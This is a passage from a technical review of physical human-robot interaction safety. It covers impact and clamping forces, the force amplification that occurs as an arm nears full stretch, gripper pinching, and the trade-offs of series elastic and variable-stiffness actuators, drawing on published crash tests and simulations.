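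Physical demonstrations in *Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, support the simulations. The 2,350 kg robot kicked a football at its top joint speed, and the ball landed only 2 m away. The 235 kg robot then crushed a coconut, which breaks at about the same force as a human forehead, until it cracked.

Some of the effects of crushing can occur even when the person isn't against a wall. When the 2,350 kg robot hit a free-standing dummy's chest at 4.1 m/s, the trunk's inertia held it in place long enough for the robot to compress the chest to a potentially lethal depth. Haddadin and colleagues measured more than 150 milliseconds of contact, compared with about 5 for a blow to the head. They also tested blows to the head with a barrier obstructing the dummy's trunk. Raising the barrier from 80 to 160 mm almost doubled the compression force in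 the neck, from 670 to 1,296 N, although the other neck measurements showed no clear trend.

Unlike in a free impact, reducing the robot's mass is always worthwhile when the person is clamped. Cutting a robot's effective mass from 67 to 17 kg lowers the force of a blow to the head by about 7% if the head is free to move, but by half if it is clamped. Haddadin and colleagues therefore made weight reduction their main design requirement for situations where clamping is possible.

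### The press

After the blow the arm is almost still, and its mass matters only through its weight. Lens and von Stryk (2012), in *Investigation of Safety in Human-Robot-Interaction*, give the pressing force of a whole arm as

contact force = (Jᵀ)⁺ × (motor torques − gravity torques)

Here Jᵀ is the transposed Jacobian from the effective-mass formula, and ⁺ marks its pseudoinverse, which converts joint torques back into a force. The gravity torques are those needed to hold up the arm. If the arm is above the person, its weight adds to the motors' force, so an arm that can lift a load can press down with at least that load's weight.

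Lens and von Stryk measured both phases on the BioRob, a 4 kg arm that carries up to 2 kg and drives its joints through cables with springs in them. They switched off collision detection and commanded the arm to move to a point below a force plate. It struck the plate at 1.23 m/s with an effective mass of 0.37 kg. The force peaked at 178.5 N, compared with the 168 N predicted by the clamped-impact formula, and the peak lasted about 7 milliseconds. The force then settled at 17 N. They calculated that the arm could have reached 24.7 N in that posture with every motor at full torque.

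When an arm this light and weak hits someone, the peak force is far higher than the force it can keep applying. Heavier arms with high gear ratios may sustain much more of their peak force, because their gears resist being pushed backwards and many of these arms lock their brakes after a collision. The tissue can therefore stay almost as compressed as it was at the peak of the impact. Whether a person can get free of an unpowered arm depends on how backdrivable it is.

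When contact ends in clamping, ISO's guidance applies its lower limit, the one for pressing, to the initial impact as well. For the back of the hand, that limit is 140 N. Svarny and colleagues calculated the top speeds this allows for two common cobots descending towards a table where someone's hand might be. Treating the trapped hand as immovable, they got 0.13 m/s for a Universal Robots UR10e and 0.16 m/s for a KUKA LBR iiwa. Without clamping, the speeds double.

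They then ran each robot into a force-measuring device more than 400 times, always moving downwards, at 0.2 to 0.4 m/s. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% across the workspace and was highest near the base and at low heights. A single speed limit for the whole workspace is therefore lower than necessary in some places and too high in others. The UR10e never kept pressing after the impact, but this depends on how its controller responds to a collision, so it doesn't count as intrinsic safety.

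Individual force readings can also exceed the limit when the average is below it. Rustler and colleagues measured 60 such contacts at 0.4 m/s, using the software described earlier to stop the robot. They reported a mean of 98 N with a spread of 44 N, well below the 140 N limit. Correcting for the foam on the measuring device raises the mean to 117 N and the spread to 53 N. If the readings follow a bell curve, about a third of the contacts exceeded the limit. Rustler and colleagues attribute the large spread to the device's sensitivity to alignment and to the exact timing of the stop command, and they advise measuring more precisely before a real deployment.

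### Near full stretch

Posture can multiply the pressing force many times over. Consider an arm with an upper arm and a forearm, each of length L, that pushes a person directly away from its shoulder. The line of force runs from the shoulder to the hand. It passes through the shoulder joint, which therefore has no lever arm and contributes nothing. The elbow sits a little to one side of the line. If the elbow is an angle θ away from straight, its distance from the line is L × sin(θ ÷ 2), so

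F = elbow torque ÷ (L × sin(θ ÷ 2))

As the arm straightens, the sine goes to zero and the force grows without bound. The table gives values for half-metre links and an elbow torque of 50 N·m.

| Elbow's angle from straight | Distance left to full stretch | Pressing force |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 29 cm | 141 N |
| 60° | 13 cm | 200 N |
| 20° | 1.5 cm | 576 N |
| 10° | 4 mm | 1,150 N |
| 2° | 0.15 mm | 5,730 N |

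When the arm is close to full stretch, a degree of elbow rotation moves the hand only a tiny distance. The motor does the same work over a shorter distance, so the force at the hand is larger. A person who braces a nearly straight leg against a heavy wardrobe uses the same effect.

The shrinking distance also limits the danger, because the force does harm only if the arm has enough travel left to compress the tissue. A jaw with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m must deflect 6.6 mm before it reaches its breaking force. If the hand first touches the jaw with less than 6.6 mm of travel left, the arm straightens completely and passes through the singular configuration before the bone breaks.

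Haddadin and colleagues analysed the Lightweight Robot III in this way, as if it were perfectly rigid and moving slowly. With every joint limited to its maximum nominal torque, the arm could break a clamped upper jaw if contact began anywhere from about 27 cm before full stretch. They then added collision detection that triggers when the outside force on a joint reaches 10% of its maximum torque. This shrank the dangerous region to about the last 2 cm, assuming that the robot detects contact perfectly and stops instantly. (In their 2007 account they give the same 2 cm for a threshold of 5%.)

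A fuller simulation included the arm's flexible joints and a realistic reaction time. The arm straightened at its top joint speed of 120 degrees per second into a jaw 16 mm short of full stretch, with the detection threshold at 2%. The robot reversed in time to keep the force below 660 N. Detection works well here because the crushing force builds slowly enough for a controller to respond, whereas the force of a hard blow to the head does not. But detection is an active safety measure, and if it fails, the danger region returns to 27 cm.

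Tests on a real arm gave milder results than the theory predicted. Haddadin and colleagues clamped a crash-test dummy and drove the Lightweight Robot III through full stretch against its head and chest. Neither reached its injury tolerance. The chest compressed by at most 11.95 mm, when contact began 75 mm before full stretch. When contact began closer to full stretch, the chest was soft enough to let the arm straighten and pass through. When it began farther from full stretch, the joints reached their torque limits and a low-level safety stop prevented the force from rising further. The compression was still more than twice what the same arm had caused in free impacts. The tests are good evidence about this arm as built, but only partial evidence about its mechanics, because the safety stop relied on working torque sensors.

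The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) doesn't measure crushing injuries because it depends on head acceleration. A head held still by a wall barely accelerates, so the HIC stays near zero even if the jaw breaks. The robot's hand also moves slowly when the arm is near full stretch, so there is no sharp jolt to measure. Haddadin and colleagues therefore used contact force to assess injury to the face, and both force and compression for the chest. An arm optimised for a low HIC may have no protection against crushing.

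Lens and von Stryk's worst-case figure of 25 N holds only for the posture they tested. The BioRob's elbow motor can supply 6.1 N·m, and its two main links are about 31 cm long. By the two-link formula, the arm could press with about 225 N at the wrist when its elbow is 10 degrees from straight. Lens and von Stryk recognise the hazard and conclude that avoiding such postures is the only really safe solution.

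A software limit can keep an arm from stretching out fully, but only a mechanical stop at the elbow makes the protection intrinsic. In the example arm with half-metre links, a stop that holds the elbow at least 20 degrees from straight reduces reach by only 1.5 cm and caps the outward force at 576 N. Lowering the cap further requires giving up more reach or using a weaker motor. Arms with six or seven joints have other singular configurations, so one stop may not prevent them all.

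### Why a soft joint can still crush

A spring between the motor and the link lets the joint give way when something pushes on it, but this prevents crushing only while the motor holds still. If the link can't move and the motor keeps turning, the spring winds up until its torque equals the most that the motor can deliver through the gearbox, which is the same torque that a rigid joint with that motor reaches.

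The BioRob's second joint has a spring stiffness of 80 N·m per radian and a maximum motor torque of 10.4 N·m, so the motor has to turn 0.13 radians, or about 7 degrees, past the blocked link to reach full torque. With a spring eight times softer, it would have to turn about 60 degrees. At one radian per second, that takes a second instead of an eighth of a second, but the final torque on the person is the same. (If the spring reaches its mechanical stop first, the joint becomes rigid.) Haddadin and colleagues also conclude that stiffness affects how soon a robot detects a trapped person but not how hard it can eventually press, because without collision detection the robot raises its motor torque to follow its planned path.

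The extra time helps if the robot has working sensors or if the person can pull free before it runs out. A soft spring also helps with a milder fault, in which the controller holds a fixed target slightly beyond the trapped hand. The force then depends on the spring's stiffness and the distance to the target, so it stays low. But many controllers keep increasing the motor's output while an error remains, and an intrinsically safe design has to allow for the worst possible command. Something other than the spring therefore has to cap the final force, such as a weak motor or a clutch that slips.

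Soft springs add a hazard because they store energy when wound. In Lens and von Stryk's test, the BioRob's springs held 2.06 J during clamping, about seven times the kinetic energy of the first impact. Lens and von Stryk calculated that if the trapped hand slipped out and the arm then struck something, the force could reach 453 N in the worst case, two and a half times that of the first impact. Softer springs make this worse because, at the same torque, a spring eight times softer stores eight times the energy. Their remedy is to detect the clamping and let the motors give way. This works in their arm because the springs can turn the motors backwards and lose their energy there.

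### Fingers between links and in grippers

A robot can also clamp a body part between two of its own links. When an elbow folds, either the upper arm or the forearm can act as the wall, with the other as the moving mass. Haddadin and colleagues treated this as basically equivalent to clamping against a fixed surface and did not analyse it separately. The same formulas apply, but the effect of the trapped finger's position is easy to miss.

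On a link that swings about a single joint, the speed at a distance r from the axis is the joint speed ω times r, and the effective mass is the inertia I divided by r². In the clamped-impact formula, r cancels:

F = ω × √(K × I)

The impact force is therefore the same along the whole link. For an inertia of 1 kg·m², a joint speed of 1 radian per second and the stiffness that ISO's guidance gives for the back of the hand, it is about 270 N, whether the hand is a metre from the joint or right beside it. But the pressing force rises towards the joint as the lever arm shrinks, so the link's slow movement there is more dangerous than it looks.

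Designers can reduce the hazard by leaving a gap wider than a finger between links when the joint is fully folded, or by covering the joint so that nothing can get in. Both measures work without power, but neither removes the danger to a thicker body part, such as a wrist or forearm, if the joint can close far enough to reach it.

Parallel robots, in which several jointed legs support one moving platform, have many gaps that can pinch a person. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) models a pinch within a leg as two separate forces on its links. The controller has to distinguish a pinch from an ordinary collision because it responds to a pinch by opening that leg. *SafePR* (2025) reports 72 collision and clamping experiments with this kind of active reaction, and all the forces stayed within the limits in ISO's guidance. In one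 clamping test, the robot at first failed to release fully, and the contact lasted 300 milliseconds.

A gripper clamps whatever it closes on, so free impact hardly applies and arm speed is beside the point. Its task sets the force. A gripper that holds an object between two flat fingers by friction alone needs

grip force = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

from each finger. A 2 kg object with a friction coefficient of 0.5 takes about 20 N. A slippery 10 kg object, with a coefficient of 0.2, takes about 245 N before any allowance for acceleration, well above the 140 N that ISO's guidance permits for sustained pressing on the back of a hand.

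Padding the fingertips spreads the load, and rubber pads also increase friction, which lowers the grip force the task requires. Fingers shaped to support the object from below can lower it further. These measures don't resolve a conflict between holding the load and releasing a person when the power fails. Many grippers use a spring or a self-locking screw to hold their load without power, and this mechanism also keeps a person's finger trapped.

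## Springs between the motor and the arm

A spring in a robot's joint can soften an impact, but it can't stop the arm from crushing someone. A geared motor's reflected inertia often exceeds the inertia of the link it drives, and a spring between the two lets the link stop before the rotor does. How much this softens a blow depends on how stiff the joint was without the spring, how heavy the link is, and which part of the body it hits.

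### How a series elastic actuator works

Engineers traditionally made the connection between a motor and its load as stiff as possible, because stiffness makes position control quick and precise. Pratt and Williamson objected to this practice in *Series Elastic Actuators* because gears add friction, noise and backlash (free play between the teeth), and multiply the rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. When something strikes the link, the gear teeth have to accelerate all that inertia at once. In light actuators, gear strength limits the peak torque more often than the motor does.

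In their design, the gearbox turns one end of a steel torsion spring and the other end turns the link. The only torque that reaches the link is the spring's:

joint torque = K × (motor angle − link angle)

K is the spring's stiffness in N·m per radian, and the motor angle is the angle at the gearbox's output.

Suppose the spring is relaxed, with both ends turning at the same speed, when the link hits something and stops. The rotor keeps turning and winds the spring, but the torque can rise only as fast as the angle between the two ends grows. Pratt and Williamson's prototype had a 25 W motor, a 66:1 gearbox, a reflected inertia of 0.02 kg·m² and a spring of 34 N·m/rad. If its link stopped dead at 2 radians per second with the motor coasting, the spring torque would be 0.3 N·m after 5 milliseconds and would peak at 1.6 N·m after 38 milliseconds. With a joint stiffness of 15,000 N·m/rad, the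 same rotor would produce 35 N·m in under 2 milliseconds.

The spring also turns force control into position control. Motor current doesn't reliably indicate the force at the link, because gear friction absorbs an unknown part of the motor's torque. The spring's twist gives the torque directly. To apply 3.4 N·m, the prototype's controller turns the motor until the spring has twisted by 0.1 radians, and geared motors can turn to an angle accurately. An error of a thousandth of a radian changes the torque by only 0.034 N·m, compared with 15 N·m in the joint with a stiffness of 15,000 N·m/rad.

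Real joints cover this whole range. *Bounded Collision Force by the Sobolev Norm* (Haninger and Surdilovic, 2018) gives stiffnesses of 20 to 1,000 N·m/rad for series elastic and variable-stiffness actuators, and about 10,000 for the KUKA LBR iiwa, a cobot with torque sensors in its joints. A standard harmonic drive, a compact gearbox with a thin flexing ring inside, exceeds 15,000, so even a joint without a deliberate spring flexes slightly.

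Pratt and Williamson built their actuator for the arms of Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. They listed less damage to the robot's surroundings as a benefit, but they were mostly interested in protecting the gears from shocks and controlling force accurately and stably.

### The case for soft joints

In 2004, the two research groups that introduced the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) to robotics turned the same property into an argument about people. If the spring is soft enough, they reasoned, a person struck by the arm has to stop only the link. The group from outside Stanford expressed this as a compound inertia:

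effective mass = link mass + rotor mass × K ÷ (K + γ)

Here the masses are the effective masses at the point of contact, and K is the joint's stiffness at that point, in newtons per metre. The constant γ is the stiffness at which half of the rotor's mass contributes to the impact. The group set γ to 3,000 N/m because that value matched its simulations of one light joint, with a 0.1 kg link, a 1.2 kg rotor and a rubber cover with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m.

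The table applies the formula to that joint. Its last column uses the impact formula for a 4 kg head that is free to move and a speed of 2 m/s.

| Joint stiffness at the contact point | Effective mass | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 1.30 kg | 140 N |
| 30,000 N/m | 1.19 kg | 135 N |
| 3,000 N/m | 0.70 kg | 109 N |
| 300 N/m | 0.21 kg | 63 N |
| 30 N/m | 0.11 kg | 47 N |

Softening the joint cuts the force by two thirds. HIC falls more than 50-fold as the spring goes from rigid to perfectly soft. The unit error in the group's HIC values multiplied all of them by the same factor, so it doesn't affect this ratio.

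In its strongest form, the argument is that a spring does more than soften the impact. It works without sensors or power, and it acts in the first milliseconds, when no controller can. It also seems to let the designer add torque without making the arm hit harder. A stronger arm needs bigger motors or higher gear ratios, both of which add reflected inertia, but the spring would keep that inertia out of the collision. The view is still current. Mehta and Losey (2025), in *Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators*, write that the softer the spring, the safer the system during impact.

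### A large motor at the base and a small one at the joint

A soft spring makes an arm slow to respond. To remedy this, Pratt and Williamson had already suggested connecting two differently tuned actuators to the same joint, much as a loudspeaker combines a woofer and a tweeter. Zinn and colleagues developed this idea into a whole arm. They observed that the large torques in most tasks change slowly because their main function is to hold up the arm and its load, while fast torques are mostly small corrections for disturbances. Even when a task requires abrupt reversals, the faster components of the torque are smaller than the slow ones.

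In their arm, large motors at the base therefore supply the slow torques through springs, and small motors at the joints supply the fast ones through stiff connections with a low gear ratio. With the base motors alone, the two-joint prototype could follow position commands up to about 2 Hz. Adding the small motors raised this to 5 Hz and reduced the shoulder's tracking error from about 0.04 to 0.004 radians. Vibration in the test stand kept the researchers from going further.

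In their calculations, the two-motor arm's advantage over a conventional arm grew with the payload. A conventional arm needs more motor torque to carry more, which increases its reflected inertia, while the spring in the two-motor arm isolates most of that increase. The two-motor design can therefore add task force with little added danger from impact, but it does not reduce the danger of crushing.

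Shin, Sardellitti and colleagues, in *Design and Control of a Bio-Inspired Human-Friendly Robot*, later replaced the large electric motors with McKibben muscles, which are inflatable tubes in braided sleeves that shorten by about 22% when filled with compressed air. They have no rotor or gearbox, and the air itself acts as the spring. In the revised elbow, two muscles on each side pull a cable around a pulley. They produce up to 8.1 N·m, twice as much as in the first version, and the arm is lighter. The muscles alone could control force up to 6 Hz. Adding a small electric motor to make up the difference between the commanded and actual torque raised this limit to 26 Hz.

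Shin and colleagues calculated the largest effective mass of several arms in one posture, with the elbow at a right angle. It was 24.9 kg for the PUMA 560 industrial arm, 3.5 kg for the two-motor Stanford arm, 2.1 kg for a human arm and 1 kg for the air-muscle arm. By the impact formulas, at the same speed, the 25-fold reduction from the PUMA to the air-muscle arm halves the force on a free head and cuts the force on a clamped head to a fifth.

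The arm with air muscles has an effective mass 3.6 times lower than the two-motor arm's, partly because it carries less. Shin and colleagues also divided each arm's effective mass by its payload, which gave 0.058 kg per newton for the two-motor arm and 0.032 for the arm with air muscles. These values imply payloads of about 61 and 31 N. Per newton of payload, the effective mass of the arm with air muscles is 1.8 times lower.

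Compressed air also stores energy. Zinn and colleagues had earlier called this a serious hazard in air-driven arms, because the arms' controllers respond too slowly to manage it. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that a burst muscle could cause a sudden high torque, and planned to add a skin to contain the burst and a brake on every joint. A brake that has to detect the failure and engage in time is an active safety measure, so this remedy gives up some of the intrinsic safety that the soft drive provided.

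### Testing the claim on a head

Haddadin and colleagues simulated the DLR-Lightweight Robot III hitting a dummy's head at three joint stiffnesses, to check whether softer joints would have helped in their crash tests. They used a head model fitted to measured impacts. HIC was 28.8 in all three cases, and the contact force hardly changed. The softer springs reduced only the force inside the joint and spread it over a longer time.

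This result arises because the head had nearly left contact by the time the joint spring began to load. Another of the group's models of this arm allows a rough estimate of how much force a softer spring could have removed. In that model, the joint has a stiffness of about 13,000 N/m at the contact point, compared with 100,000 N/m for an upper jaw. When the arm's 4 kg link hits a 4 kg head at 2 m/s, the contact force peaks at about 890 N after 7 milliseconds. By then the rotor has moved about 2.5 mm further than the link, so the joint spring is pushing with 33 N. A spring ten times softer would push with about 3 N, which would reduce the peak force by less than 4%.

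Haddadin, Laue and colleagues (2009) state in *Kick it with Elasticity* that, in general, the rotor stops contributing to the impact once the joint is less stiff than the point of contact. The compound-inertia formula is consistent with this, but its constant of 3,000 N/m came from a collision through soft rubber. A jaw is 20 times stiffer than that rubber, so a joint that hits a jaw can be much stiffer and still keep the rotor from contributing. The Lightweight Robot's joints are already soft enough to do this without added springs.

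The 2010 follow-up by Haddadin and colleagues found the same for full-scale robots with flexible joints, and described conditions under which an elastic drive can be more dangerous than a rigid one. *On Impact Decoupling Properties of Elastic Robots and Time Optimal Velocity Maximization* (Haddadin, Krieger and colleagues, 2012) then analysed how the maximum contact force depends on joint stiffness, link inertia, and the stiffness and inertia of whatever the robot hits. A designer therefore needs to consider all of these when choosing a spring.

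Haninger and Surdilovic found a compatible result for contact with a fixed surface. They modelled the first joint of a KUKA lightweight robot, with a reflected motor inertia of 3.19 kg·m² and a link inertia of 4.5 kg·m². At low joint stiffness, removing the motor from the model made no difference. At high stiffness, including the motor raised their collision measure by 50%. That measure increases with peak force but isn't the force itself. The clamped-impact formula gives a force increase of about 31% if this rotor were locked rigidly to the link.

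In the same simulation, a controller that regulated joint torque removed much of the motor's contribution even in the stiffer joints. The simulated surface was soft enough that the force took about 20 milliseconds to peak, which gives a controller several times longer to act than a blow to the head does. The result is therefore consistent with the crash tests, in which reacting made no difference.

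The evidence against springs therefore shows only that adding one to an already flexible lightweight arm does almost nothing to soften the hardest blows to the head. The HIC comparison also comes from a one-dimensional simulation, and Haddadin and colleagues explicitly exclude very stiff, heavy industrial robots from their conclusion.

### Where a spring does help

The abdomen is much softer than a jaw, so contact lasts longer and the rotor has time to catch up with the link. To study football matches between people and robots, Haddadin, Laue and colleagues simulated a kick to the abdomen at 7.5 m/s, a speed few robot arms reach. The robot's leg had a reflected motor mass of 13 kg and a link mass of 4 kg, and the person's torso weighed 34 kg. They compared the Lightweight Robot's own joint stiffness with values ten times higher, ten times lower and a hundred times lower.

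With the stiffest joint, the motor and link struck as one mass, and the force exceeded 2.5 kN, the abdominal limit the researchers took from car-crash testing. The impact formula gives about 3.6 kN for a rigid 17 kg leg and about 2 kN for the 4 kg link alone. With a joint as stiff as the Lightweight Robot's, the force of the link's impact stayed below the limit, but the motor's impact followed about 50 milliseconds later and caused a second, larger peak. Softer joints delayed the motor's impact further.

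That delay is useful only if the robot reacts during it. When the simulated robot detected the collision and braked, the second peak fell to about the height of the first in a joint as stiff as the Lightweight Robot's, and disappeared in the softest joint. This protection is active because it depends on detecting the collision. The researchers also tried damping the joint, which turned some of the motor's energy into heat. A soft, well-damped joint kept the force below the limit without collision detection, so its protection is intrinsic.

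Springs also help most when the rotor is heavy compared with the link. In the light joint from the table, the rotor makes up over 90% of the moving mass, so decoupling it from the impact cuts the force on a free head by 68%. In the DLR arm, decoupling the 13 kg of motor from a rigid 17 kg assembly would cut the force by only 21%, because the remaining 4 kg is enough to deliver 71% of the maximum force to a free head. If the head is clamped, the same change halves the force.

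These savings have to outweigh the extra speed that a spring can give the link. A link driven through a spring can reach about twice the motor's speed, which doubles the impact force. For the DLR arm's masses, a perfectly soft joint at that speed would hit a free head 57% harder than a rigid joint limited to the motor's speed. A clamped head would receive about the same force from either. For the light joint, the spring would still reduce the force on a free head by 37%. Haddadin and colleagues judged that in the worst case, at full speed, a compliant joint is more dangerous than a stiff one. That is true for an arm with links as heavy as theirs, but not for every design.

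Springs most clearly benefit the robot's own gearbox. In the crash tests, impacts at 1 m/s or more pushed the Lightweight Robot's joint torques above their specified maximum for several milliseconds. Haddadin, Laue and colleagues later fitted a football boot to a prototype joint containing a spring, mounted the joint on a large industrial robot and drove it into a ball at up to 3.7 m/s. With a rigid part in place of the spring mechanism, the peak torque almost reached the gearbox's limit. With the spring at its softest setting, the peak stayed far below that limit. However, a softer spring twists further and may hit its end stop.

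In their simulations of the same kind of kick, making the joint 10 or 100 times softer than the Lightweight Robot's left the force on the ball almost unchanged but greatly reduced the force in the joint. A low torque reading in a springy joint is therefore poor evidence that the robot hit a person gently.

### The energy left in a wound spring

The BioRob arm, which Lens and von Stryk designed for work close to people, is a nearly ideal case for springs. Two of its motors sit in the first link, and the other two act as a counterweight in the second. At the three outer joints, the motor's reflected inertia exceeds the link's, so isolating it with springs makes a large difference. The effective mass at the hand is below 0.4 kg in ordinary postures, about a tenth of the DLR arm's effective mass in its crash tests.

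A light arm can still injure someone at high speed. The unloaded BioRob reached 6.88 m/s while drawing an average of only 54 W. In the earlier table of fracture speeds, a robot with an effective mass of 0.4 kg breaks a free upper jaw at about 3.5 m/s, half that speed. Lens and von Stryk conclude that the arm's low mass makes operation safe even at high speed, but the impact they measured was at 1.23 m/s. That measurement supports their conclusion well at moderate speeds but can't support it near the top of the arm's speed range.

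The springs themselves are a separate hazard. In the clamping test described earlier, the hand arrived with 0.28 J of kinetic energy, but the springs ended up holding 2.06 J while the arm pressed with just 17 N. A person might barely notice the danger, because a small force can hold back a large amount of energy if the spring is soft. For a single joint,

stored energy = torque² ÷ (2 × K)

The arm's second joint has a spring stiffness of 80 N·m/rad and stores 0.68 J at its full torque of 10.4 N·m. The fourth joint has little more than half that torque, but its spring stiffness is only 6 N·m/rad, so it would store 3.2 J at full torque, provided the spring can wind 59 degrees.

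If the trapped hand slips free, the springs unwind and throw the arm forwards. Putting all 2.06 J into an effective mass of 0.37 kg would give it a speed of 3.4 m/s, nearly three times its speed in the original impact. Lens and von Stryk's worst case of 453 N follows from the clamped-impact formula with the contact stiffness they measured, 50,000 N/m:

F = √(2 × 50,000 × 2.06) ≈ 453 N

This assumes no energy is lost to friction and the arm hits something immovable, so a real release would be weaker. But a safety rating that listed only this arm's 25 N pressing force would leave out a blow up to 18 times as strong.

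Power failure doesn't necessarily remove the hazard. BioRob's springs can unwind through its backdrivable motors, but a self-locking gearbox would keep the springs wound and the person trapped. Higher task forces make the problem worse because the energy stored in a given spring grows with the square of the joint's torque. If the torque doubles, the spring must be four times stiffer to store the same energy.

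### Sag, vibration and slow response

A soft joint is harder to position accurately. A 2 kg load held half a metre from a joint with a stiffness of 80 N·m/rad twists the spring by 7 degrees and lowers the hand by about 6 cm. The first joint of the DLR arm has a stiffness of about 20,000 N·m/rad, so the same load at the same distance would lower the hand by a quarter of a millimetre. A controller can correct for the sag if it measures the twist, but the hand still bounces when the arm picks up or drops the load.

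Strong corrections to the arm's position can make the arm unstable. Mehta and Losey analysed the standard arrangement, in which a controller measures the position of the load and adjusts the motor to correct it. Such a controller can't guarantee stability in contact with a person if it acts more stiffly than the physical spring, so a soft spring limits the robot to weak corrections.

They instead controlled the motor's position and added a damper beside the spring. They tested this design on a small linear actuator with loads of 0.1 and 0.6 kg. As they raised the controller's stiffness, the load settled faster than with the standard arrangement, which eventually became unstable. At low stiffness settings, however, friction from the damping left a larger position error. The damper also made the actuator stiffer. In ten sudden pushes, its stiffness averaged 2,292 N/m, more than twice the spring's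 own 1,005 N/m. Mehta and Losey consider this still soft enough to cushion a collision, but they measured the actuator's stiffness when pushed, not the force of its impact on a body.

The spring also limits how fast the arm can change its force. To reverse the torque on the link, the motor first has to unwind the spring and then wind it the other way, and most of its effort goes into turning its own inertia around. Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Torque Port for Series Elastic Actuators*, give the largest alternating torque that a geared motor can deliver through a spring at high frequencies:

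largest torque = motor's maximum joint torque × K ÷ (J × ω²)

J is the motor's reflected inertia and ω is 2π times the frequency. The joint has a 100:1 gearbox, a reflected inertia of 1.56 kg·m² and a spring of 780 N·m/rad. With its motor limited to 100 N·m, it delivered only 3.2 N·m at 20 Hz. A spring half as stiff would halve that torque, and no change to the controller can raise it. A higher gear ratio would lower it further, because gearing raises reflected inertia more than it raises motor torque.

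Pratt and Williamson accepted this drawback, though their equations contain the same inertia term. They argued that an actuator's ability to change its force quickly while the load stands still isn't the only thing that matters, since many natural tasks involve a moving load. In such tasks, the spring's deflection can supply part of the motion, leaving less for the motor to do.

Jia and colleagues instead added a small motor that acts directly on the link, as in the Stanford arm, but without gears and on the same axis as the spring. With this motor, the joint closely followed torque commands of 0.5 N·m up to at least 17.5 Hz, compared with 1.2 Hz without it. With the controller set to zero torque, the motor also reduced the joint's resistance to a slow push by hand from about 0.5 to 0.05 N·m.

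The benefit shrank as the torque increased. At 5 N·m, the range doubled from 5 to 10 Hz. At 15 N·m, the second motor gave no advantage, and both versions stopped at 7 Hz because a guard on the test rig limited the energy in the spring. The small motor can supply 3 N·m at most, so nearly all of a large task force still has to come through the spring. Delivering that force faster with the same main drive requires a stiffer spring.

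## Actuators that change their stiffness

If a joint's spring has constant stiffness, making it soft enough to cushion a blow also makes the joint sag, vibrate and respond slowly. A variable-stiffness actuator has a second motor that adjusts the joint's mechanical stiffness while the robot works. The joint can then be stiff when the arm places a part and soft when it swings past a person. But the controller sets the stiffness, so the protection depends partly on software even though the springs are mechanical.

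### How the mechanisms work

One design copies muscles. A person stiffens an elbow by tensing the biceps and triceps together. In an antagonistic actuator, two motors likewise pull on the joint from opposite sides, each through its own spring. *Muscle Coactivation in the Sky* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to drones, gives the joint torque as

joint torque = R × [f(x₁ − Rθ) − f(x₂ + Rθ)]

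R is the radius of the joint's pulley, θ is the joint angle, and x₁ and x₂ are the distances the motors have pulled in their tendons. The function f gives a spring's force for a given stretch.

If both motors pull equally, their forces cancel and the joint stays where it is. Whether it also becomes stiffer depends on the springs. Moving the pulley's rim by 0.1 mm stretches one spring and relaxes the other, and the table shows the net force that pushes the joint back.

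| Initial stretch of both springs | Linear springs (1 N per mm) | Hardening springs (force in N = stretch in mm, squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.2 N | 0.4 N |
| 2 mm | 0.2 N | 0.8 N |
| 3 mm | 0.2 N | 1.2 N |

The springs have to harden, meaning that they get stiffer as they stretch. Linear springs can't vary the joint's stiffness, because each extra millimetre adds the same force however far the spring is already stretched. With the squared springs in the table, the joint's stiffness is proportional to x₁ + x₂ and its resting angle is (x₁ − x₂) ÷ 2R. The motors therefore set the stiffness by pulling against each other and the position by moving together.

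In *VSA-II*, Schiavi, Grioli and colleagues made an ordinary spring act as a hardening one by putting a four-bar linkage between it and the joint. The further the joint deflects, the more each extra degree twists the spring. A drawback of opposed motors is that both have to keep pulling to hold a stiff setting, as Wolf and Hirzinger point out in *A New Variable Stiffness Design*. Gears that can't turn backwards would hold the setting without power, but they are less efficient.

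A lever can vary the stiffness with a single linear spring. The joint turns one end of the lever, the spring resists at the other, and a motor slides the pivot between them. With the pivot at the joint's axis, the joint turns without moving the spring and has no stiffness. With the pivot at the spring's axis, the joint can't move the spring at all and is rigid. In between, for small deflections,

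joint stiffness = spring stiffness × (a ÷ b)²

where a is the distance from the pivot to the joint's axis and b is the distance from the pivot to the spring's axis. The ratio counts twice because the lever changes both how far the spring twists and how much of its torque reaches the joint. Sliding the pivot from one third of the way along to two thirds makes the joint 16 times stiffer. Aiple, Gregoor and Schiele (2019), in *A Dynamic Robotic Actuator with Variable Physical Stiffness and Damping*, built a joint of this kind with a range of 0.2 to 313 N·m/rad.

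Wolf and Hirzinger's VS-Joint, built at DLR, uses a cam instead. Springs press four rollers into the hollows of a curved disk. When the link deflects, the disk turns and forces the rollers up its slopes, and the rollers push the joint back towards the centre. A small motor stiffens the joint by compressing the springs further.

Once the joint carries a load, its stiffness no longer depends only on these settings. Unloaded, the VS-Joint can have any stiffness from zero to 5.5 N·m per degree. But its cam gets steeper away from the centre, so a load also stiffens the joint. Under a steady load of 80 N·m, half the joint's maximum, Wolf and Hirzinger's formulas give a stiffness of about 26 N·m per degree at the softest setting and 17 at the stiffest. The order reverses because weakly compressed springs let the load push the rollers further up the slope. Schiavi and colleagues also calculated that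 a load narrows the range of stiffness in their antagonistic joints, because the motors must use some of their torque to hold the load.

### Stiff when slow, soft when fast

Antonio Bicchi's group at the University of Pisa, one of the two that brought the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) into robotics, proposed making variable-stiffness joints stiff at the start and end of a move, when the arm is slow and needs quick acceleration or accuracy. The joints would be soft in the middle of the move, when the arm is fast and a collision would do the most harm.

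To compare designs, the group calculated the shortest time for a move from rest to rest during which a collision at any instant would stay below a chosen injury limit. The calculation assumes the best possible controller, so differences in the result come from the mechanics. With a rigid joint, the arm accelerates at full torque to the highest safe speed v, coasts, and brakes at full torque. If a is the acceleration at full torque,

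shortest time = distance ÷ v + v ÷ a

A rigid joint must move slowly to be safe because the rotor's inertia adds to the impact of any collision. A spring of constant stiffness raises the safe speed, but a very soft one makes the link slow to respond, so moves are fastest at an intermediate stiffness. Adding a small, directly connected motor, as in the Stanford arm, shortens the move when the spring is soft but makes almost no difference when it is stiff. Variable stiffness gave the shortest times, provided the stiffest setting was at least three times as stiff as the softest.

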